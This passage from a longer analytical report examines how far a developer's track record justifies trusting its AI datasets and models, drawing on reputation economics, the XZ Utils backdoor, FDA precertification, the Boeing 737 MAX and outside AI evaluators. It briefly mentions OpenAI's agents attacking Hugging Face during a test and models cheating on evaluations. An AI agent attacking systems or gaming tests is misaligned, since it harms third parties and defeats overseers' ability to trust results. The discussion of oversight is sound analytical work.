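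This is a problem for buyers who combine a developer's record with other people's assessments. The earlier calculation, in which passing a test raised the chance that the established developer's model was sound from 86 to 95 per cent, assumed that faulty models pass 30 per cent of the time whoever made them. Suppose the assessors know the developer's name and are more lenient as a result, so that they pass 60 per cent of its faulty models and 98 per cent of its sound ones. A pass then raises the chance only to 91 per cent, and a buyer who still believes 95 per cent has counted the developer's record twice. Assessors can prevent this by testing models without knowing who made them, so that the buyer can consider the record afterwards.

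Names don't always have such a large effect. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. Huber and colleagues used a single paper and an extreme difference in fame, so most names probably matter less than Smith's did. It is unclear which experiment better predicts the effect of a company's name, because a company is an institution but may be as famous as a laureate.

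### How a good name can make a developer reliable

Reputation can also affect how a developer behaves. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market in which nobody enforces contracts, buyers cannot fully judge quality before they buy, and sellers care only about money. They worked out when such sellers would still deliver the quality they promised.

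A seller that cheats saves the cost of good work. Buyers then discover the poor quality, tell one another and stop buying, so the seller loses all its future profit. A seller will therefore deliver good quality only if that future profit is worth at least as much as the gain from cheating once. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work, the seller has no future profit to lose and will cheat. So buyers who want good quality have to pay more than it costs to produce. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned high wages because people entrusted them with precious metals.

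Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, expressed the condition as an inequality. Let *p* be the price, *c* the cost of careful work, *c*₀ the cost of careless work, and *r* the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. Honesty pays if:

(1 + *r*) / *r* × (*p* − *c*) ≥ *p* − *c*₀

The left side is the present value of earning *p* − *c* now and in every later period. The right side is the profit from selling careless work once at the full price. Rearranging gives the lowest price at which honesty pays:

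*p* ≥ *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀)

Suppose the hospital's developer sells one dataset a year. Careful labelling costs £100,000, careless labelling costs £40,000 and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The lowest price at which cheating is no more profitable than careful labelling is then £100,000 + 0.10 × £60,000 = £106,000. At that price, the developer can label carefully and earn £6,000 a year indefinitely, which is worth £66,000 today, or label carelessly and earn £66,000 once.

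This gives the group another reason to accept Transfer, the step from the developer's past releases to its next one. Even an unscrupulous developer may keep producing sound datasets to keep its customers. But this reason depends on the developer's prospects as well as its record. If the hospital bargains the price down to £101,000, the developer's record is unchanged, but careful work is worth only £11,000 to it and cheating is worth £61,000.

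The argument is harder to apply to datasets and models that developers give away. A university team that shares its data may still hope for citations, grants or later contracts, and could lose those, while someone who posts anonymously on Kaggle has almost nothing to lose.

### When the incentive fails

The calculation assumes that buyers discover careless work within a year and that the developer expects to stay in business. If either assumption fails, the price must be higher for careful work to pay. Shapiro derived formulas for slow and uncertain detection, and the same reasoning applies to a developer that might close.

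| Situation | Lowest price at which careful work pays |
|---|---|
| Buyers always discover careless work within a year | £106,000 |
| The developer has a one in five chance of closing each year | £122,500 |
| Buyers have a one in five chance each year of noticing careless work | £130,000 |
| Buyers discover careless work only after five years | £136,600 |

Faults in datasets can stay hidden for years, so the last two rows are probably the most realistic. A minimum standard would lower the price. If the law required every developer to spend at least £70,000 on labelling, cheating would save only £30,000, and a price of £103,000 would be enough in the simplest case.

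If everyone knows that next year's dataset will be the developer's last, no price is high enough to keep the developer honest, because it will have no later sales to lose. Klein and Leffler show that the problem then spreads to earlier years. Buyers will pay only what careless work is worth next year, so the developer has no reason to protect its name this year either. But if nobody knows which dataset will be the last, a higher price can still keep the developer honest.

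A very large gain from cheating has a similar effect. At £106,000 a dataset, the developer's future profit is worth £60,000. Suppose a national health service orders a dataset ten times the usual size, and careless labelling would save the developer £600,000. The developer could then gain far more by cheating than it would lose, even if it had never cheated on a smaller order.

The economists Rasmusen and Perri point out that in Klein and Leffler's model, a high price assures quality only if buyers know what the product costs to make. Otherwise, buyers can't tell whether a price of £130,000 includes a generous premium or just reflects inefficient labelling. Klein and Leffler suggest that buyers can look for spending that a firm could not recover if it lost its customers, such as advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop. By this reasoning, an expensive product launch is some evidence that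 a developer expects to be in business for a long time.

In many companies, several teams share one name. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, analysed how a group's reputation affects its members' behaviour. Suppose ten teams in a company each sell one dataset a year at £106,000, and buyers judge the company by its average quality. One team lowers its quality to save £60,000, and buyers respond by permanently reducing every team's price premium by a tenth. This costs the company £60,000 in future profit, but the careless team bears only £6,000 of that.

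The company therefore has to discipline its own staff. In Tirole's 1993 version of the paper, workers who would otherwise cut corners work carefully because they fear dismissal. The threat of dismissal works only if the company can find out who did poor work and the job is worth keeping. A company with a good name can charge more, so its workers have more to lose. A company with a bad name may be unable to motivate even new staff, so it may keep that name long after the people who earned it have left. As a result, two companies that hire the same kinds of people can end up with opposite reputations, and both reputations can be accurate.

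A shared name can also encourage good work. Rasmusen (2012) argues in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* that a firm can use its reputation for one product to make people believe its promises about another, though only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. The hospital's developer has released fourteen good text datasets. If the customers for those datasets would leave over a faulty X-ray dataset, the developer has more reason to label X-rays carefully, even if the two kinds of work share no skills. But those customers may never hear about the fault.

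### Interests and signals

The political scientist Russell Hardin based an account of trust on incentives of this kind. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) summarises his view as saying that you can trust people if it is in their own interest to take your interests into account. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. On his account, hospitals could trust a developer that depends on their repeat business, although philosophers who think that trust involves goodwill would say that the hospitals merely rely on it. Hardin's account also implies that a developer becomes less trustworthy to hospitals as soon as it decides to leave the medical market, even if its record hasn't changed.

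Rosenstock doubts that this account helps people identify trustworthy developers, because they can't observe a developer's motives. They can still find out about some of the circumstances that create those motives. The hospital group, for example, could ask whether the developer has other medical products planned, how much of its income comes from hospitals, and whether its contract promises a refund for a faulty dataset.

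Developers can also try to demonstrate good intentions. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical principles achieves little by itself, since a developer with no intention of following them can publish the same words. A signal is more useful if it is hard to fake or requires a sacrifice to send. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which only an agile animal can do. The bright colours of poisonous frogs are a less reliable signal, because some harmless frogs have them too.

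Suppose 90 per cent of careful developers publish ethical principles and 80 per cent of careless ones do. Someone who starts out thinking a developer equally likely to be careful or careless should be 53 per cent confident that it is careful after reading its principles. Suppose also that 60 per cent of careful developers let outsiders audit their work and publish the results, but only 10 per cent of careless ones do. Someone who starts from the same even odds and learns only that the developer allows such audits should be 86 per cent confident that it is careful.

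These figures can change once developers know what buyers are looking for. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If users of Hugging Face favour models with long documentation, developers have a reason to write more of it whether or not their models improve. *Learning From the Best* turns its findings into recommendations for developers, which could help poor models find users just as much as good ones. Rosenstock adds that companies can mislead people without saying anything false, for example by publicising a good score on one test and leaving out bad scores on related ones.

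### Newcomers and shared mistakes

If buyers choose developers by reputation, an able newcomer will struggle to make the sales it needs to earn one. In Shapiro's model, buyers will pay a developer without a record only £40,000, the cost of careless work, so a newcomer loses £60,000 on its first careful dataset. After that it earns £6,000 a year, which at 10 per cent interest is worth exactly £60,000. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) therefore describes the higher price an established developer charges as compensation for investing in a reputation. But a newcomer that cannot raise the £60,000 will never get started, however good its work. If buyers took five years to recognise good work, it would have to bear the loss five times.

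Some evidence from academic publishing suggests that showing names puts newcomers at a disadvantage. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences, some of which let reviewers see authors' names. At those conferences, people new to the conference wrote a smaller share of the articles, even after the study allowed for each conference's size, age and reputation. The conferences may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide.

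Making anonymity optional may not help much, because well-known authors have less reason to choose it. IOP Publishing strongly encouraged authors to anonymise their submissions to its physics journals. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers 156,015 submissions to 57 journals, found that first authors with more citations were less likely to anonymise theirs.

Relying on names also spreads a famous developer's errors. Suppose 5 per cent of a famous developer's datasets are faulty, compared with 10 per cent of lesser-known developers' datasets. If twenty hospitals all use the same dataset from the famous developer, the expected number with a faulty dataset is one, compared with two if each hospital uses a dataset from a different lesser-known developer. But sharing a dataset also creates a 5 per cent chance that all twenty hospitals have the same fault. With twenty different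 developers whose faults are independent, the chance that at least half the hospitals are affected is less than one in 100,000. Hospitals with different datasets could also discover faults by comparing results.

Koch and colleagues found that face recognition researchers relied heavily on a small number of datasets. Their makers later retracted two of the eight most used, one of them (MS-Celeb-1M) because of serious ethical violations. Popular models can also spread faults, because developers often adapt them to build new ones.

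Fame also attracts scrutiny, which can offset some of this. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 38.5 per cent of the researchers who answered the invitation agreed to review the paper when it named Smith, compared with 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Similarly, a widely used dataset has more users who might find its faults. But wide use does not guarantee thorough inspection, as the mislabelled documents in RVL-CDIP showed.

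Newcomers can partly make up for the lack of a record by passing independent tests, as the earlier figures showed, or through a trial in the hospital. The group could run a newcomer's model alongside its radiologists for three months, without letting the model affect anyone's care, and compare the results. But one hospital bears the cost of the trial and every other hospital benefits, so each has a reason to let another go first. A newcomer with enough money could solve this by paying for the trial.

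A newcomer can also rely on someone else's reputation. It might hire well-known radiologists, or ask a respected university hospital to vouch for its labels. The hospital's endorsement is good evidence if its radiologists have checked the labels and bad labels would hurt the hospital, but it is no evidence if the hospital has only lent its logo. Rosenstock warns that developers can "launder" signals through academic or government channels, which makes commercial claims look like disinterested research.

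### The XZ Utils backdoor

Some people build a good record in order to abuse it. XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, used on many Linux computers. For years its main maintainer was an unpaid volunteer. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained that the project moved too slowly and pressed the maintainer to share control. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the authority to publish new versions.

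In February 2024, after more than two years of apparently good work, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ Utils. It would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on other people's computers. Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered it in March while investigating why logins took about half a second too long. He announced it on 29 March, before the affected versions had reached most of the computers that use the software.

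A person can do good work in order to win people's trust and betray it later, which Goldman's espresso machine cannot do. A good record therefore does little to distinguish an honest contributor from a patient attacker. Suppose one new contributor in 10,000 is a patient attacker, and every such attacker does two years of good work. Half of the honest contributors do the same, while the others lose interest or turn out not to be good enough. After two good years, the chance that a contributor is an attacker has risen from one in 10,000 to about one in 5,000. That chance is still very small, so the maintainer wasn't foolish to trust Jia Tan, but Jia Tan's two years of good work gave the maintainer no protection against a patient attacker.

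Klein and Leffler's argument helps explain why a good reputation did not keep Jia Tan honest. They assume that buyers know who the sellers are, and that a seller caught cheating cannot restart in the same business under a new name. "Jia Tan" was probably a pseudonym, which its user could abandon once the backdoor was in place. The backdoor was also worth far more than anything an honest volunteer could expect to gain from the project.

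Requiring a three-year record instead of a two-year one would only have delayed the attack. A better protection is to have a second person check important changes, however good the first person's record. Part of the malicious code was in the versions that Jia Tan published but not in the public source code, so a careful comparison of the two could have exposed it. The hospital's developer faces a similar danger if one long-serving employee can alter 200,000 labels without anyone else checking the changes.

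### Checking who made an artefact

A developer's record is relevant only if the dataset or model really comes from that developer. Someone could upload a faulty model to a sharing platform under a name that resembles a well-known company's, or tamper with a genuine model after its release.

A digital signature helps to prevent this. The developer uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact contents of a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the code against the file, and the check fails if even one label has been changed.

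Jiang and colleagues found that few developers on Hugging Face used such protections in 2022. Only 199 of 6,243 organisations had verified their identity by showing that they controlled a web domain. Only 132 of 63,182 model repositories contained signed changes, and only two verified organisations had such a repository. Any member with edit permission could also change any of their organisation's models. An engineer who chose a model because of its developer's name therefore often had no reliable way to confirm who had made it or last changed it. These figures may have improved since.

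A valid signature shows who released a file, but not whether the file is sound. Jia Tan's signatures on the backdoored versions of XZ Utils were genuine. A signature on the hospital's dataset also would not show where the developer got its material. A third of the X-rays might come from another collection, or the developer might have adapted its model from one a stranger uploaded. The eighteen sound releases would then be evidence about only part of the work, and the group would need to find out who did the rest.

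## Judging the developer instead of the product

Entitlement is the premise that a user who has good reason to think a dataset or model is sound may rely on it without inspecting it. A research group that does so is mostly risking its own time if the dataset is bad. A hospital takes the risk on behalf of its patients, and a regulator on behalf of every hospital in the country, so both need to know how much checking a developer's track record can replace.

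### Three corrections to computational reliabilism

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the main idea of computational reliabilism but think it leaves out the people who use a system. Their example comes from KIARA, a research project that adapts robots for exploring places that may be radioactive. A police officer remotely steers the robot through a suspected bomb laboratory, while AI software recognises objects, helps to open doors and maps the radiation. Hundreds of developers may have written parts of that software, and the officer can't find out how well each tested their part.

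Reliability belongs to the whole process by which a person comes to believe something, including how they interpret the output. Suppose the robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows how such software goes wrong will be more cautious. Similarly, the radiation map works for solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may also contain radioactive material that isn't solid. An officer who knows this will not treat a clear map as proof that the room is safe. The same map can therefore be part of a reliable process for one officer and an unreliable one for another.

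The hospital's model works the same way. In the earlier example, it flagged 140 of 1,000 patients, and 95 of the flags were right. If physicians treat each flag as a diagnosis, 45 of their 140 diagnoses will be false, but very few will be false if they order an echocardiogram and wait for the result before diagnosing. This dependence on how physicians use the flags also makes the developer's record harder to interpret, because the hospitals that judged the eighteen earlier releases sound may have had unusually careful users.

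Schmidt and Blatt's second correction is that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when more is at stake. In a well-known example they borrow, you drive past your bank on a Friday, see long queues and decide to come back on Saturday because you remember that the bank opens then. If not getting to the bank by Saturday would cost you a small fine, most people would say you know it will be open. If it would be disastrous, they are more inclined to say that you should check the opening hours first. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge pragmatic encroachment, but many deny that it exists. They can say that you know the same thing in both cases but need to be more careful in the second. On either view, a hospital needs better evidence before using a model on patients than before using it in a pilot study.

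The third correction is that most people cannot assess a system's reliability themselves, so they need certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards. Schmidt and Blatt say that a certifier must see the system's "construction model", which lists its main parts and how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect in use, and what they have done about them. For the KIARA robot, the certifier should also assess the officers' training, because the map is reliable only when used by someone who understands its limits.

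### Who certifies the certifiers?

A hospital that relies on a certifier has to decide whether to trust it, and will probably judge by the certifier's record. Schmidt and Blatt reply that certifiers work under constant scrutiny from experts, and that people in liberal democracies are usually justified in trusting them because critics are free to expose misconduct. Their reply works only if someone actually scrutinises the certifiers. A certifier's mistakes may also take longer to discover than a developer's, since users who see a certificate have less reason to look for faults.

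Still, the certifier's record can be much easier to use than the developer's. Suppose one certifier has passed 400 products, ten from each of 40 developers, and none has turned out to be faulty. The hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the certifier's passes are wrong. With the same confidence, ten clean releases from a single developer would rule out only fault rates above 26 per cent. The certifier has also seen the evidence about this particular product, so what Hardwig calls the chain of appeals to authority ends with someone who has examined that evidence.

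These advantages depend on the developer neither choosing the certifier nor supplying the labels used in the test. If each certifier would pass one faulty product in ten, and they err independently, a developer that can try five in turn has a 41 per cent chance of getting a faulty product certified. A certifier that tests the hospital's model against the developer's own labels adds almost no evidence, however honest the certifier is. When both conditions are met, certification still requires the hospital to trust someone, but there can be more evidence about the certifier's reliability than about the developer's.

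### The FDA's precertification pilot

In July 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began testing whether it could assess a company first and then review its software less closely. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes the idea as approving products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer. The FDA tried this because software developers revise their products every few weeks or months, while the basic law on medical devices dates from 1976.

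FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) proposed that appraisers judge a company on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A company that passed could sell some lower-risk software without prior review and would get a faster review for riskier products. In return, it would monitor how its products performed in use and share the results.

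The FDA's precertification was to have two levels. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019), the first was for companies with little or no experience of delivering software, and the second for those with a "proven record". A newcomer with no record of outcomes could therefore qualify for the first level through its conduct alone.

The plan also allowed for threats to Sameness. A merger, a major reorganisation, a move into a new clinical field or a recurring fault could trigger a new appraisal. The FDA recognised that units within one company may have very different cultures, and let companies decide which unit to put forward. This is sensible if the certificate covers only that unit's products, but it also lets a company choose its best team.

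RAPS lists the nine participants as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. FDA staff visited each for two days. The FDA stopped at nine because a federal agency needs special approval to request the same information from ten or more organisations.

The pilot ended in September 2022 with FDA's report *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). The agency had found that measuring how a company's processes worked over time was more informative than reading its written procedures alone. It collected 250 such measures, including complaints, defects, security and how often a company had to withdraw an update. But it had begun the appraisals without fixing the criteria, so the results were too vague to support decisions about products. Medium-length summaries of the appraisals left FDA reviewers with more questions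 than answers. Both a bare statement that the company had passed and a full report worked better.

The FDA concluded that information about how a company develops software could serve for many of its products at once. It also concluded, most importantly for Entitlement, that appraising the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, the agency needed more work before it could say which were safe to exempt based on an appraisal alone.

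The pilot was a poor test of whether well-run companies make safer software. The FDA assumed from the start that consistent, rigorous processes produce safe and effective products. Nine volunteers with few eligible devices between them could not have shown much either way, and the agency had no power to demand extra information from them. The agency said it stopped because the full programme would need a new law. One expert told RAPS that he felt vindicated, because he had warned the agency about this early on.

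### What the FDA did next

By late 2026, no similar programme had replaced precertification. FDA's page on the pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, still presents a change in the law as the way to proceed. Meanwhile, a company tried to get something similar by another route.

Most medical software reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI software, to exempt certain radiology programs from this review if the manufacturer already had a clearance for the same type of product and met other conditions, including a plan for monitoring the product in use. RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including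 some built on new designs or data sources. The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, quotes a letter from the FDA. The agency wrote that an earlier clearance does not show that the manufacturer is good at the processes behind the cleared device, that those processes would suit a different device, or that the manufacturer would use them again. These are objections to inferring skill from success and to Sameness. A program that detects one disease may need different experts, data and methods of establishing the right answer from a program that detects another.

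The agency also had evidence from several years of reviews. It had put on hold every application that eventually led to a clearance under one of its product codes for such software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. By this crude measure, experienced manufacturers did no better than new ones, though their problems may have been smaller, and a hold doesn't mean that a device was faulty. But if regulators had skipped the reviews for manufacturers with earlier clearances, they would have missed problems in every case.

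Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would easily notice if a change made the software less safe. The FDA replied that nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the software has misled someone. For example, when software flags a mammogram as suspicious, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell whether the flag was correct.

The FDA has since started a pilot, TEMPO, that waives some requirements, including authorisation before sale, for selected manufacturers of devices that help to manage certain chronic diseases. It announced the first of these manufacturers in July (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2026). According to *Staying on TEMPO*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the FDA expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each clinical area and will exclude devices that could pose a serious risk. When the guide was written,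 the FDA had not said how much evidence a manufacturer would need. Like precertification, TEMPO gives chosen companies lighter treatment, but it limits the possible harm by restricting which devices are eligible.

The FDA is considering a competence test for medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes a discussion paper from August 2026 that takes medical training and licensing as its model. Under medical licensing, even a new doctor from a famous medical school has to pass the exam. A device would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. It might then run in the background on real cases without affecting care, or clinicians might judge its answers. After release, it would be retested periodically. But FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is for discussion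 only and does not propose a policy change.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than the FDA's pilot by letting a manufacturer's employees do part of the regulator's checking. A unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing could approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, partly because they employ far more specialists than it does.

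In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when it appeared too high. The software relied on a single sensor and kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it.

Aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reviewed the FAA's approval and reported in 2019 that Boeing had given the FAA only fragmented information about MCAS, and had not updated some certification documents after making the software more powerful. The US Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

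The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in that role said they perceived potential undue pressure. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

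Boeing's earlier 737s had flown for decades with a good safety record, but they did not have MCAS. The record was therefore strong evidence about the parts that had stayed the same and very weak evidence about MCAS, the part that caused the crashes. Boeing also had a reason to play down the difference. Airlines would save money if pilots could switch from the older 737 without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. A developer is a poor judge of whether its new product is like its old ones when it benefits from people thinking so.

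Earlier, passengers' trust in aircraft seemed reasonable because someone other than the manufacturer had inspected them. But Boeing's own employees inspected much of the 737 MAX. Brundage and colleagues, who use aviation as a model for AI, note that the plane's crashes show that even a seemingly robust safety system needs constant vigilance.

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in a law passed in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and to review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating work that depends on those assumptions. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. This lets a company earn back responsibility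 while the regulator still sees a regular share of its work.

### Making claims checkable

Regulators have an alternative to either trusting a developer or inspecting everything it makes. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can produce evidence, though not necessarily mathematical proof. For example, "two radiologists read every image independently" can be a verifiable claim if the developer has kept the right records, whereas "we take labelling seriously" is not.

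Suppose the hospital's developer logged who read each X-ray, when, and what label they chose before seeing anyone else's. An auditor could pick 60 images at random and compare the logs with the radiologists' own accounts. If 5 per cent of the images had only one reader, the auditor would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The hospital would no longer have to infer from earlier datasets that the developer probably did the work on this one.

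An auditor can see confidential material, such as patients' reports or training methods, and publish only whether the claim is true. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) adds that audits create trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has consequences. Auditors therefore need good reasons to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns. Brundage and colleagues considered licensing auditors but doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field. They also discussed a market in which the government sets the required level of safety and private bodies compete to provide oversight. Such a market would need to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

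Other proposals are meant to reveal faults that the developer has missed or would rather not disclose. Developers can hire people to attack their systems before release, or pay outsiders who find faults afterwards. In 2021 Twitter offered rewards to researchers who found biases in the software that cropped its users' pictures. Sharing incident reports is harder to arrange, because the first company to publish its failures looks worse than competitors that say nothing. Avin and colleagues suggest letting companies report anonymously to a trusted third party until the law requires disclosure. Anonymous reports would help everyone learn which faults to look for, but a hospital couldn't use them to compare developers.

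Both groups recognise that this approach has limits. Some important claims cannot be verified, and evidence about a developer's competence may reveal little about its motives. Brundage and colleagues define trustworthiness as routinely providing enough evidence for one's claims. A developer's past still matters on this view, but mainly as a history of claims that others could check.

### Assessors inside the companies

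By late 2026, two leading AI developers had let outside assessors work with them much more closely than in a normal audit. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

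OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These assessors are close to the certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt want, because they can learn how a system works and how its developer behaves. An assessor inside the company can also notice what nobody thought to put in a report, such as a test that the staff quietly dropped. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their power, because a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish its findings.

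An agreed scope can also leave out the most important facts, as the one-week limit on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack might have done. Readers can allow for a limited scope if the assessors state it. Redactions are harder to allow for, because readers can't tell whether they hide trade secrets or something embarrassing. Assessors can help by saying whether any redaction affected their conclusions, as METR did in that investigation.

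METR works at both companies, so it can compare them, which few outsiders can do. But if it misses some kind of danger at one company, it may miss it at the other too. The main limitation for the hospital is that these assessors study large general-purpose systems, and no such assessor works inside a company that sells chest X-rays.

### Regulating developers as entities

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to certain large companies instead of certain models. A company would be covered if, for example, it spent more than a set amount on AI research each year, perhaps $1 billion. The same year, Anthropic proposed transparency rules that would also apply only to developers above a certain size.

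Most earlier proposals had based their threshold on the computing power used to train a model. One objection is that developers can now improve a model's results considerably by letting it work longer on each problem, which does not count as training. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varies so much that two models trained with the same computing power may have very different abilities.

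Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks are not tied to any one model. A company may fail to protect its research from thieves, or use a powerful system internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a law that applied only when a company started selling a model would have come too late. Regulating the company also spares small firms and universities from rules written for much larger organisations.

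The case for regulating models starts with the fact that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever makes it. A small company might build one cheaply by adapting a larger company's published model, and so stay below any spending threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is a useful first filter because developers can measure it and can estimate it before training begins. Models from the same company can also behave very differently, as the results on cheating showed, so a regulator that looked only at a company's procedures could miss a bad model.

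These positions are easier to combine than they may seem, because whom a law covers is a separate question from what it requires. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, as well as information about each new frontier model when they release it.

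The FDA's precertification pilot offered companies less scrutiny if they could show that they were well run. The entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would instead give companies more scrutiny because of their size, however good their records are. Someone could therefore support entity-based regulation and still think that a good record should never excuse a product from testing.

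### What a record may change

A good record can reasonably reduce checking when a fault would do limited harm. Suppose a test costs £5,000 and catches 70 per cent of faulty models. It is worth running if the expected harm it prevents is more than £5,000:

chance of a fault × 0.70 × harm from a faulty model > £5,000

This leaves out the loss from rejecting a sound model. The better the developer's record, the more harm a faulty model would have to cause for testing to be worthwhile.

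| Developer | Chance that the model is faulty | Harm above which the test is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 50% | £14,000 |
| 18 sound releases out of 20 | 14% | £52,000 |
| A very long, excellent record | 1% | £714,000 |

If a faulty model would waste £30,000 of a research group's time, the group should test a model from an unknown developer but can skip the test for a developer with eighteen sound releases. If a faulty model would do £10 million of harm to patients, the test is worthwhile unless the chance of a fault is below about one in 1,400. To be 95 per cent confident from the record alone that the chance is that low, a hospital would need to see about 4,200 clean releases in a row, far more than any developer of medical datasets has made.

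A record can also excuse a developer from resubmitting evidence that is the same for every product. If a regulator has recently examined how a company tracks changes to its software, it gains little by examining this again for each new program. The FDA's findings support skipping these repeat reviews but not the clinical tests, because clinical results depend on the particular program and the patients it is for.

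When the stakes are high, a developer's track record is most useful for deciding where to look for errors. Suppose the hospital's developer admits that it ran short of radiologists and let software label a tenth of the new images. Both of its earlier failures involved software labels. If 5 per cent of the software labels are wrong and all the other labels are right, 0.5 per cent of the whole dataset is mislabelled. A radiologist who checks 300 images drawn at random from the whole dataset has a 22 per cent chance of finding no errors. If 100 of the 300 come from the software-labelled images, that chance falls below 1 per cent. The other 200 can still come from the whole dataset, in case the fault is somewhere new this time.

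A bad record can likewise help direct checks, but a good one should not be a reason to skip them. The FAA had the most to learn from examining what was new about the 737 MAX, and it could not learn from Boeing's decades of experience with the older aircraft whether one sensor was enough. When a new feature could kill people and nothing like it has been used before, the developer's record should not affect the decision whether to test it.

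The developer's record also should not influence the people testing the product, or the hospital will count it twice. The record should not replace proof that the developer could easily provide, either. If the logs would show whether two radiologists read every image, and the developer refuses to let an auditor see them, the hospital should not accept eighteen sound releases in their place.
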